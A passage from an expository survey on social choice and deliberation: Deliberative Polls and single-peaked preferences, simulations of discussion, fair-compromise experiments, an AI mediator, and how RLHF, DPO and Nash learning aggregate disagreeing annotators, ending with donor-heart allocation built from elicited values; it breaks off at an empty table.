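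People's rankings could also come to fit a line because they copy the rankings of politicians they trust, without understanding the issue in the same way. List and colleagues take the larger increases among better-informed participants as evidence that people were not only copying. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody assigned participants to learn more or less, and attentive people may also be quicker to pick up a politician's ranking.

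Part of the Texas result may reflect participants forming a clear preference for the first time rather than coming to see the issue alike. In three of the polls, only about two-thirds of participants had a single favourite electricity policy before the weekend, and nearly all had one afterwards. Someone without a favourite cannot fit a line under List and colleagues' definition. Among participants with a favourite, the share fitting the best line fell slightly in all three polls, in one case from 63 to 58 per cent. Counting only participants with a favourite hardly changes the New Haven result on tax sharing, where the share rises from 57 to 82 per cent instead of from 52 to 80.

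The polls also provide no example of discussion removing a cycle, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend. On eight of them, a different option was the Condorcet winner afterwards, so discussion often changed which option would win, but not whether there was a winner. The case for discussion as a protection against cycles rests on the general tendency for cycles to become less likely as more people's preferences fit one line.

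The Australian poll shows why the share can fall even as people learn. Participants ranked a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament, and the Queen. Before the weekend, the best line had the directly elected president in the middle. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle, and the number of participants who ranked that option first had risen from 69 to 209 out of 343. But many of the less informed kept rankings that fitted only the old line, so the share of them fitting the best line fell from 86 to 68 per cent.

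William Riker, who thought that cycles undermined the meaning of majority decisions, conceded in 1982 that a common view of the political dimension would prevent them. He expected such a view only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue that has received little attention may still be important.

### Was it the discussion?

Participants in a Deliberative Poll also read briefing materials, follow the news and talk to their families, any of which might change their rankings. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated these influences with an experiment inside the New Haven poll of March 2002. They randomly assigned half of the 16 small groups to discuss tax sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon, and the other half to do the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire before the weekend, between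 the two sessions and after the weekend.

The table shows the share of each half whose rankings on tax sharing fitted a common line.

| Discussed first | Participants | Before | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing | 68 | 47% | 78% | 76% |
| Airport | 64 | 56% | 63% | 84% |

In both halves, most of the increase came during the discussion of tax sharing. Both had received the same briefing materials, so reading them cannot explain the difference in timing. Factual knowledge followed the same pattern. By midway, the half that had discussed tax sharing had improved from 24 to 64 per cent correct answers on that subject, and the other half only from 27 to 34 per cent.

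With so few people, the midway gap of 15 points is slightly less than two standard errors, so it would be weak evidence on its own. The reversal in the second half of the weekend makes chance a less likely explanation. The sample is also selective, since only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part.

The order of discussion made little difference to the results on the airport. Both halves began at 80 per cent or slightly above and ended at about 85. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles about it in the previous year, compared with seven that mentioned tax sharing.

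### What meta-agreement requires

People may not share an understanding of an issue even when one line fits most of their rankings, and Ottonelli and Porello argue that such an understanding would have to be surprisingly detailed. Suppose everyone agreed to judge policies by productivity alone and agreed on how productive each one was. They would all rank the policies the same way, which is full agreement rather than meta-agreement. To leave room for dispute, the group needs two values, such as productivity and fairness. Its members must also believe that whenever one policy is more productive than another, it is less fair, and they must agree about what every policy would do.

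The energy example depends on such an opposition. If wind became cheaper than gas but remained more expensive than coal, a person who cared only about cost would rank the options coal, wind, gas. That ranking puts gas, the middle option, last, just as Cal did with the budget for a half-built clinic.

The polls give this criticism some support. After a weekend of discussion, more than a third of participants still had rankings that did not fit the best line on the average little-discussed issue. But a group can avoid cycles without full meta-agreement, because opposite rankings cancel out.

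### Simulated discussions

Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to study how discussion changes rankings if people simply adjust to each other. The simulated participants tended towards single-plateaued profiles, in which a person may have several neighbouring options tied for first place. Rad and Roy argue that when people can express ties, these profiles, unlike single-peaked ones, allow a consistent group ranking. They also argue that the reasoning from meta-agreement to single-peaked profiles does not extend to single-plateaued ones. So discussion may prevent cycles even without meta-agreement, the usual explanation for its benefits. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences.

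Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis, repeated the simulations without ties, using 51 participants and three options. Participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, everyone else adopts the ranking with the lowest penalty, which is

*b* × (distance from their own ranking)² + (1 − *b*) × (distance from the announced ranking)².

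The number *b* is a person's bias towards their own opinion. One measure of the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options they order differently. Suppose *b* is 0.8 and someone who ranks A, B, C hears the opposite ranking, C, B, A.

| Possible new ranking | Distance from own | Distance from announced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 3 | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = **1.6** |
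| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |

This person makes one small change, to either B, A, C or A, C, B, which have the same penalty. If the announced ranking differs from their own on only one or two pairs, they do not move. Rankings therefore stop changing once no one's ranking is the exact opposite of anyone else's, which leaves at most three of the six possible rankings. If those three are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the group may have the same cycle as the town council.

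Sahrani's results fit this account. With this measure and a bias between about 0.73 and 0.85, exactly three rankings always remained, and some groups that had started without a cycle ended with one. Below 0.73, no cycles remained with any of the three distance measures tested. Nobody knows how biased real people are, but in the Deliberative Polls enough participants changed their minds to replace the Condorcet winner on most issues, which suggests that they were not so stubborn.

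Simulated participants also never give reasons, so the model cannot represent meta-agreement, as Sahrani points out. Sahrani built another model in which people average one another's views, weighted by trust, both about policies and about where candidates stand on them. In this model, discussion reduced cycles and brought profiles closer to single-peaked. But compared with data from America in One Room, an American deliberation experiment, the model made people's policy opinions converge too much. Participants' original opinions predicted their final ones better than the model did.

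Both models assume that participants are honest. Sahrani proves that a participant in Rad and Roy's model can sometimes gain by announcing a false ranking. Discussion therefore does not remove the incentive to misreport preferences, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite found in voting.

### What people accept as a fair compromise

If people still disagree after talking, they need a way to divide gains and losses that they can accept as fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared two methods, the sum of utilities and the Nash product. They asked adults in the United States to advise a health department on three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals' effects were measured in dollars cut from the cost of a medical visit.

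| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw one or both of two charts. In one chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, and in the other, the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume.

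| Charts shown | Chose the largest product when the rules disagreed | Chose the largest sum when the rules disagreed | Chose the option both rules favoured when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

The product won by a wide margin in every condition, even when the only chart was the one designed to display the sum. The condition without charts is harder to interpret because, when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent chose it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

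These figures are weaker evidence about multiplication than they may seem. Every outcome in this set was 1, 51 or 101. Ties aside, the two rules can then disagree only when the product favours 51 for everyone and the sum favours 101 for two groups and 1 for the third. In that case, someone who wanted an equal division or wanted to protect the worst-off group would make the same choice as someone who multiplied.

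Moore and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons. Participants also preferred the option chosen by the product to the one chosen by a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to the one chosen by a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty. The trend was the same when outcomes were drawn at random from 1 to 101. This is better evidence for something like the product, though Moore and colleagues don't suppose that people multiply in their heads. In earlier experiments, Norman Frohlich and others had found that people prefer a larger total to a rule that only helps the worst off.

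The wording may have mattered too. People asked for the best compromise might look for a proposal that gives every group something, but they might choose differently if asked which policy would do the most good. The task also avoided the hardest part of comparing different people's gains. Within each scenario, all three groups gained in the same unit, whether dollars, minutes of travel, days of waiting or years of life, and participants had no reason to think that a dollar mattered more to one group than to another.

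The choice of rule matters more often for some sets of decisions than for others. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral and social judgements, and the rules gave different results in 0.7, 1 and 15 per cent of cases.

Participants in that study decided alone. Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) point out in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* that most research treats a person's view of fair distribution as fixed, although most real decisions about distribution follow a discussion that could change that view.

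### A language model as mediator

A group can try to write a proposal that everyone accepts instead of choosing between fixed ones. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether a language model can help groups do this. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it.

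Tessler and colleagues trained language models on ratings from earlier participants to produce statements that would win as much approval as possible from a small group. Each member of the group writes an opinion on a political question. One model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a statement. Members then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

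More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They generally preferred the system's statements to those human mediators wrote from the same opinions, and their views tended to converge during the discussion. The revised statements gave dissenting opinions a prominent place rather than simply following the majority. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. They caution that the method still depends on who takes part.

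Critics have mostly questioned the system's design rather than its statistical results. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, objects that the system gives humans a secondary role in their own deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the relationships between citizens that make deliberation democratic. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* (2025), by members of the original team, presents the system as a possible way to ease the conflict between wide participation, political equality and serious discussion, and says this will take further empirical, technical and theoretical work.

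Approval of a statement is also a different kind of agreement from the one in the Deliberative Polls. *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong explanation of the research, notes that the team measured consensus and the fairness of the process. Those measures do not show whether participants' rankings of policies came closer to fitting a common line. People may endorse the same text for different reasons, as judges do in Sunstein's theory, or because it leaves open the point on which they would vote differently.

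## What training does with annotators who disagree

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on comparisons, in which annotators pick which of two responses to the same prompt they think is better. Annotators often disagree, and developers have to use all their choices to train one model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this as a problem of social choice.

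### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*). The Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into predicted choices:

probability that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators choosing between two responses with equal rewards pick each one half the time. They pick a response whose reward is higher by 1 in 73 per cent of cases, and one whose reward is higher by 3 in 95 per cent. Developers choose the rewards that make the annotators' observed choices as probable as possible. Because the formula has a single set of rewards for everyone, it treats disagreement between annotators as random noise.

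In the second step, the policy step, developers adjust the model's probabilities of giving each response. They maximise

average reward − λ × (divergence from the original model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. If training finds the exact maximum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(*r*(*y*)/λ). When λ is small, small differences in reward have large effects. For example, if λ is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20 in favor of the first.

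Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular variant, merges the two steps and needs no separate reward model. In the idealised setting that most of the theorems below assume, it gives the same probabilities as the two-step method.

### Why rewards follow the Borda score

Suppose annotators have compared every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score at all. Raising *r*(*y*) improves the fit against opponents that *y* beats more often than the formula predicts, and worsens it against the others. At the best fit these effects cancel out, which happens exactly when

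sum of *y*'s predicted shares against all responses = sum of *y*'s actual shares against all responses.

Here a response's share against itself counts as one half on both sides. The right-hand side ranks responses by Borda score. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in a 1929 paper on tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF. A reward model that its developers treat as an estimate of quality is therefore also an aggregation rule, and like the Borda count, it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

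Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda score, the average of its win rates, is 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its score is 0.7. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
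|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of rewards can match all three shares. The fit gets each response's average right but predicts that most people prefer B to A, even though most prefer A. If the original model gave all three responses equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A.

Without C, annotators compare only A and B. They prefer A by 60 to 40, and the trained model gives A about 58 times as often as B. Adding C therefore reverses the order of A and B, even though everyone ranks C below B and the trained model would almost never give C.

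Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before they fit the reward model, to remove what they regard as noise. This changes the aggregation rule and can therefore change which response wins. Responses are then ranked by how many others they beat by a majority, which is the Copeland rule, and A comes first whether or not C is on the list.

The Borda score favours widely acceptable compromises over responses that people either love or hate, which may be what a developer wants from a model that serves everyone. Critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

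### Near-copies

Developers usually generate the responses that annotators compare, and a language model tends to produce the same answer in many wordings. The number of wordings compared can change which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators rank A, B, C and 30 per cent rank B, C, A. A's average win rate is 0.7 and B's is 0.65, so A has the higher reward. Now add a paraphrase of C that annotators like exactly as much as C. A still beats every opponent 70 per cent of the time, but B now always beats two opponents instead of one, so its average rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.77, and it overtakes A.

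Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. C and its paraphrase then share roughly the weight that C had alone, and A stays ahead. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with these weights and a small penalty on large rewards, adding a near-copy hardly changes the rewards, provided that similar responses get similar shares of annotators' support. Someone still has to choose the measure of similarity, and by some measures two answers that differ only by the word "not" are near-copies.

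### How training can overturn a unanimous preference

If each response's reward can be set independently, training gives B a higher reward than C whenever every annotator prefers B to C, because B then has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model has to score new responses too, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, and changing one response's reward changes others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. It proves that Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of similar methods can produce a reward model that scores one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The invented example below follows the paper's construction. Its two features are detail and warmth, measured relative to response C. Nine-tenths of annotators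 want as much as possible of the two combined, and the other tenth care only about having less detail.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 300 | −200 | 3.0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| D | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | **−0.007** |

Everyone prefers D to C, but C gets the higher reward. A and B differ only in detail, so separating them requires a fairly large weight on detail (about 0.0121 per point). That weight also accounts for much of the gap between B and C, which leaves a smaller weight for warmth (about 0.0057). D therefore loses more for its missing detail than it gains for its warmth. Ranking D above C would require changing weights that also determine the much larger gaps between the other responses, which would make the overall fit worse.

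A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their polynomial construction adds responses until the model can no longer fit them all freely. It uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

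These theorems prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In these cases, the annotators unanimously prefer one of two nearly identical responses, so a mistake does little harm by itself. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

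### Different populations, same comparisons

Even a perfect record of comparisons may not show which response gives people more total utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) illustrates this with a population in which most people slightly prefer one response and a minority strongly prefers the other. The table uses numbers of this kind, and each annotator in it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities.

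| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| What people gain from X instead of Y | 70% gain 1, 30% lose 10 | Everyone gains 0.047 |
| Choices in favour of X | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Average gain from X | **−2.3** | **+0.047** |

In the first population, the 70 per cent majority choose X 73 per cent of the time, and the minority almost never do. Overall, annotators choose X in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, the same as in the second population, so training gives X the higher reward in both. If the minority stood to lose 100 instead of 10, the comparisons would look the same, because someone who already chooses Y almost every time can't choose it much more often.

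Aouad and colleagues show that when the features of the compared responses differ by normally distributed amounts, a linear reward model averages annotators' utilities with unequal weights. Annotators whose choices vary less get less weight, so training discounts the people who feel most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college chatbot that should tell low-income students about Pell Grants, a form of American federal aid. Those students care a lot about the information, but they are a minority, and the reward model gives too little weight to what they want.

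Aouad and colleagues propose a method that fits only which response wins each comparison, not the size of the majority. They prove that it orders responses by average utility if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. In a test with simulated personas calibrated to real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. The first population in the table is far from symmetric, and the method would choose X there too.

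Halpern and colleagues report that, in some models with linear rewards, asking each annotator for two comparisons is enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. They add that response times can also provide information about how strongly people feel.

### The largest possible loss

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much welfare an aggregation rule can lose by relying on comparisons. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves.

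If each annotator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Suppose β is 10. About 4.8 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from every response except A. The minority's strong preference for A and the majority's weak preference against it exactly balance, so every pair of responses splits annotators 50 to 50. The comparisons then contain no clue to which response is A. But A's average utility is 0.048 and every other response's is 0.0095, so a rule that guesses wrong loses four-fifths of the possible welfare. With a long list of responses, it will nearly always guess wrong.

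When the policy step doesn't penalize changes to the model, standard training picks the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method's distortion is at most the square of the bound above. With three or more responses, the distortion is strictly greater than the bound, and for large β it is at least about β, twice the best possible.

| β | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
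|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Limiting how far the model may move from the original can make the distortion much worse, with growth exponential in β. In the example that proves this, nearly all comparisons involve a response C that the original model almost never gives. The limit keeps C rare, so the trained model is in effect choosing between A and B. Most people slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B, which makes B do slightly better than A against C. B therefore gets the higher reward, and the trained model gives B almost all the time. As in the 60–40 case, comparisons with a response that hardly matters determine which of the other two wins.

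If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can be unlimited. All these figures are worst cases over every possible population, and real annotators may be far from the worst case. The exponential result also depends on annotators comparing a mix of responses very different from the original model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two mixes are the same.

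### Keeping a cycle as a mixture

A reward model orders responses on a single scale, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no cycles, some set of rewards agrees with every majority.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed, does not use rewards. Two copies of a model respond to the same prompt, and each is trained to give the response that annotators would more often prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither copy can do better by changing the probabilities of its responses. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. This is a set of probabilities that no single response or other lottery beats on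 average.

In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. When three options form a cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 60% |
| B | 10 | 25% |
| C | 6 | 15% |

Against A, the lottery loses by 6 votes when it draws B and wins by 10 when it draws C. Its average margin is −6 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.15 = 0, and the average is also 0 against B and C. Condorcet's own repair put B first, while the lottery most often picks A. The lottery's probabilities depend on the margins, not on how many people support each option.

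Nash learning also achieves the lowest possible distortion, whether or not there are limits on how much the model can change. An equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that a response can't win that often unless its average utility is at least a certain fraction of its opponent's, and this fraction corresponds to the lowest possible distortion.

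Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because the model keeps several responses in use. They prove that, without a penalty or ties, the model mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three. In the 60–40 case, A is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning gives A every time, including to the 40 per cent who rank it last. Mixing therefore protects minorities only when the majority's preferences form a cycle, and how much this helps them depends on how common cycles are.

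### How common cycles are among responses

A handful of annotators may judge a prompt that has countless possible responses. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the number of annotators, *m*, fixed and let the number of responses, *n*, grow. If annotators rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast for any *m* of at least 3. The probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to

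*n*^(1 − *m*/⌈*m*/2⌉),

where ⌈*m*/2⌉ is half of *m*, rounded up. For three annotators this is 1/√*n*, so four times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about half as likely. For any even number of annotators it is 1/*n*. The result also holds when some rankings are more likely than others, as long as the differences stay within fixed limits.

Random rankings greatly overstated the number of cycles in elections, and they may do so here too. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) doesn't help settle this, because its cycles are artificial. Its test data come from responses that scorers had rated on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Each comparison in a cycle uses a different criterion, chosen so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

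In *TASTE* (2026), designers ranked AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 cases for each. Random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1 per cent of cases. The actual rate was no higher than that on any criterion, and on four it was too low to be easily explained by chance. This suggests that the designers varied around a weak common ranking rather than splitting into opposing camps. But they share a profession, and may agree more about layouts than the public would about a political or moral question.

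A larger dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two unnamed language models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests 57,477 of its votes on 64 models for cyclic patterns. Because chance alone can produce cycles, the test compares the real votes with artificial ones generated by a fitted Bradley–Terry formula. But pooling votes across many prompts and people can also create cycles, so a cycle between models would not show that the responses to any single prompt form one.

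### What one more annotator can do

Some failures have been easier to measure because researchers can change one ranking and recalculate the result. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) does this with CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 profiles, in each of which an average of about 17 people rank four responses. Using original probabilities from real language models, the paper compares DPO and Nash learning with a rule that multiplies each response's original probability by a factor based only on its Borda score.

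| Could this happen? | Borda-based rule | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator moves a response up and it becomes less likely | No | No | Yes, if the penalty is small |
| A new annotator ranks a response first and it becomes less likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training on two sets of rankings gives a different result in the reverse order | No | No | Yes |

DPO and the Borda count differ in the middle row, although both put responses in the same order when everyone ranks all of them and the original model produces them equally often. In one CoVal profile, adding an annotator who ranked a response first reduced its probability under DPO from 87 to 27 per cent. In another, adding an annotator who ranked a response last raised its probability from 7 to almost 100 per cent. This happens because a new ranking changes the fitted rewards of all the responses, and another response's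 reward can rise by more than that of the response the new annotator ranked first. A small λ then magnifies the difference.

To see how common this was, Holliday and colleagues looked at profiles where one annotator could change a response's probability by at least one percentage point. Depending on the method and settings, between 13 and 332 of the 1,399 profiles qualified. With λ at 0.1, DPO's default, adding an annotator had a perverse effect in about 14 to 20 per cent of the qualifying profiles, or less than 5 per cent of all profiles. The median effect was mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points. When the original probabilities were equal, the effects under DPO were negligible. They also trained three families of language models with DPO, and nearly all the predicted failures occurred.

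Nash learning can make a response less likely when an annotator moves it up their ranking, unless the penalty weight is at least 0.375 (or 0.125 if everyone ranks all the responses without ties). Munos and colleagues reported results with a weight of 0.008. On the CoVal data, about 5 per cent of the sensitive profiles showed this failure at a weight of 0.01, and none did at 0.1.

The order of training mattered more often. In at least 18 to 21 per cent of all profiles, at a weight of 0.01, splitting the annotators into two groups and training on one after the other gave results that depended on which group came first. In one case, reversing the order switched the model from always giving one response to always giving another. Developers often train in several stages, so an order they choose for convenience could determine whose preferences prevail.

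### Training that enforces the conditions

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that produces rankings a linear reward model can represent and that respect every unanimous preference. The rule fills the ranking from the top, trying responses in order of how many others they beat by a majority. At each position, it places the first response that some set of weights could put there while still respecting unanimous preferences. It also reproduces the majority ranking whenever majorities rank all the responses consistently. Its guarantee assumes that each annotator's ranking can be described by some weighted sum of the same features, which may not be true of real people.

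Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. In the invented example of detail and warmth, the large differences between A, B and C outweigh the small one between C and D. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. The model can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Real comparisons will never be perfectly balanced, but developers could choose or reweight them to bring them closer to balance.

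*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) allows any features and comparisons, and adds a separate correction to each response's reward. In the same invented case, raising D's reward by slightly more than 0.007 would put it above C. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous and every majority preference by a fixed margin. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always comes first.

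The corrections apply only to responses that annotators have already ranked, so a developer can't use them to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that also penalises the weighted sum for each preference it gets wrong without the corrections. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of real people's rankings, the resulting weights violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than weights from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Many violations remained, which is unavoidable when no weighted sum of the features can produce the required ranking.

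Holliday and colleagues offer a training objective that implements their Borda-based rule exactly. A developer calculates the Borda scores in one pass through the data, then trains the model so that differences in these scores determine how much more likely each response becomes. This removes all three failures in the table above, but it does not restore independence, so in the 60–40 case, adding C would still put B ahead of A.

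## Systems built from what stakeholders said they value

Developers can learn from annotators' comparisons which responses people prefer, but not what people want a system to achieve. They can instead ask people which outcomes or rules they want, combine the answers and build the system from the result. Developers still have to put the answers on one scale or decide which to leave out.

### Donor hearts

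The United States is reviewing its policy for allocating donor hearts, which ranks patients in tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. A newer policy for lungs gives each patient a score that combines several attributes. To help set its weights, organisers asked people which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, mattered more. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that such questions confuse means with ends. People may want fewer patients to die while waiting without knowing how much weight blood type should get to achieve that.

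They therefore asked people to compare the results of whole policies. Each question described two policies, with six figures for each. In one question, the first policy gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart and gave transplants to 63 per cent of patients from disadvantaged areas. The second gained 10.4 years but gave transplants to 57 per cent of patients from those areas. People could choose either policy or answer that it was too close to call.

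Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each of the six outcomes from 0 to 1 and assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. They proved that without a restriction like this, the number of questions needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Under this assumption, each answer rules out some weights. Suppose only years of life and survival on the waiting list mattered, and someone preferred one policy to another when it was 0.2 better on the first and 0.3 worse on the second. Years of life must then carry at least 60 per cent of their total weight.

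The software first picks questions that split the remaining possibilities near the middle. If 30 of these questions are not enough, it switches to a slower method that discards candidate weights until it reaches a set accuracy. This method always reaches that accuracy if the person answers consistently.

Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to academic communities, not to people on the waiting list. The 26 people who finished it, 14 of whom had doctorates, answered about 40 questions each. Another 22 gave up after an average of eight questions.

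Each person who finished then answered ten more questions as a test. Their fitted weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers, or 91 per cent if a prediction also counts as correct when it rates the two policies within 0.1 of each other. Language models that were also given people's written explanations did no better. For the 13 people who wrote explanations, the best language model predicted 79 per cent of the answers and the weighted sum 82 per cent, a difference of four answers out of 130. A weighted sum still can't express every view, such as caring about the transplant rate in disadvantaged areas only until it matches the rate elsewhere.

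### Averaging the weights

A person's answers determine only the ratios between their six weights, because doubling all of them would not change any answer. Someone therefore has to choose the scale of each person's weights before averaging. Zilberstein and colleagues define the average for weights whose squares add up to 1, and note that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. The two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose Ana cares only about years of life, and Ben cares equally about years of life and survival on the waiting list.

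| | Weights add up to 1 | Squares add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (years of life, survival) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ben (years of life, survival) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Average | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.35 |
| Value of a policy that adds 0.10 to years of life and takes 0.27 from survival | **+0.0075** | **−0.010** |

The policy passes under one method and fails under the other, although Ana's and Ben's views are the same in both. The second method gives Ben more influence because he divides his concern between two outcomes. Someone who cared equally about all six outcomes would have a total weight of 2.45, compared with 1 for someone who cared about only one.

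Each method is therefore an interpersonal comparison. Making each person's weights add up to 1 is a form of relative utilitarianism, so the result depends on the range set for each outcome. If the analysts used a wider range of transport distances, the weight on distance would rise for everyone who cared about it, and those people would lose influence over the other five outcomes.

### What the heart policy changed

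Zilberstein and colleagues used the averaged utility to train an allocation policy on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. They compared it with the current policy and with a "greedy" one that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. The last column shows the best allocation possible with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive.

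| Outcome | Average weight | Current | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
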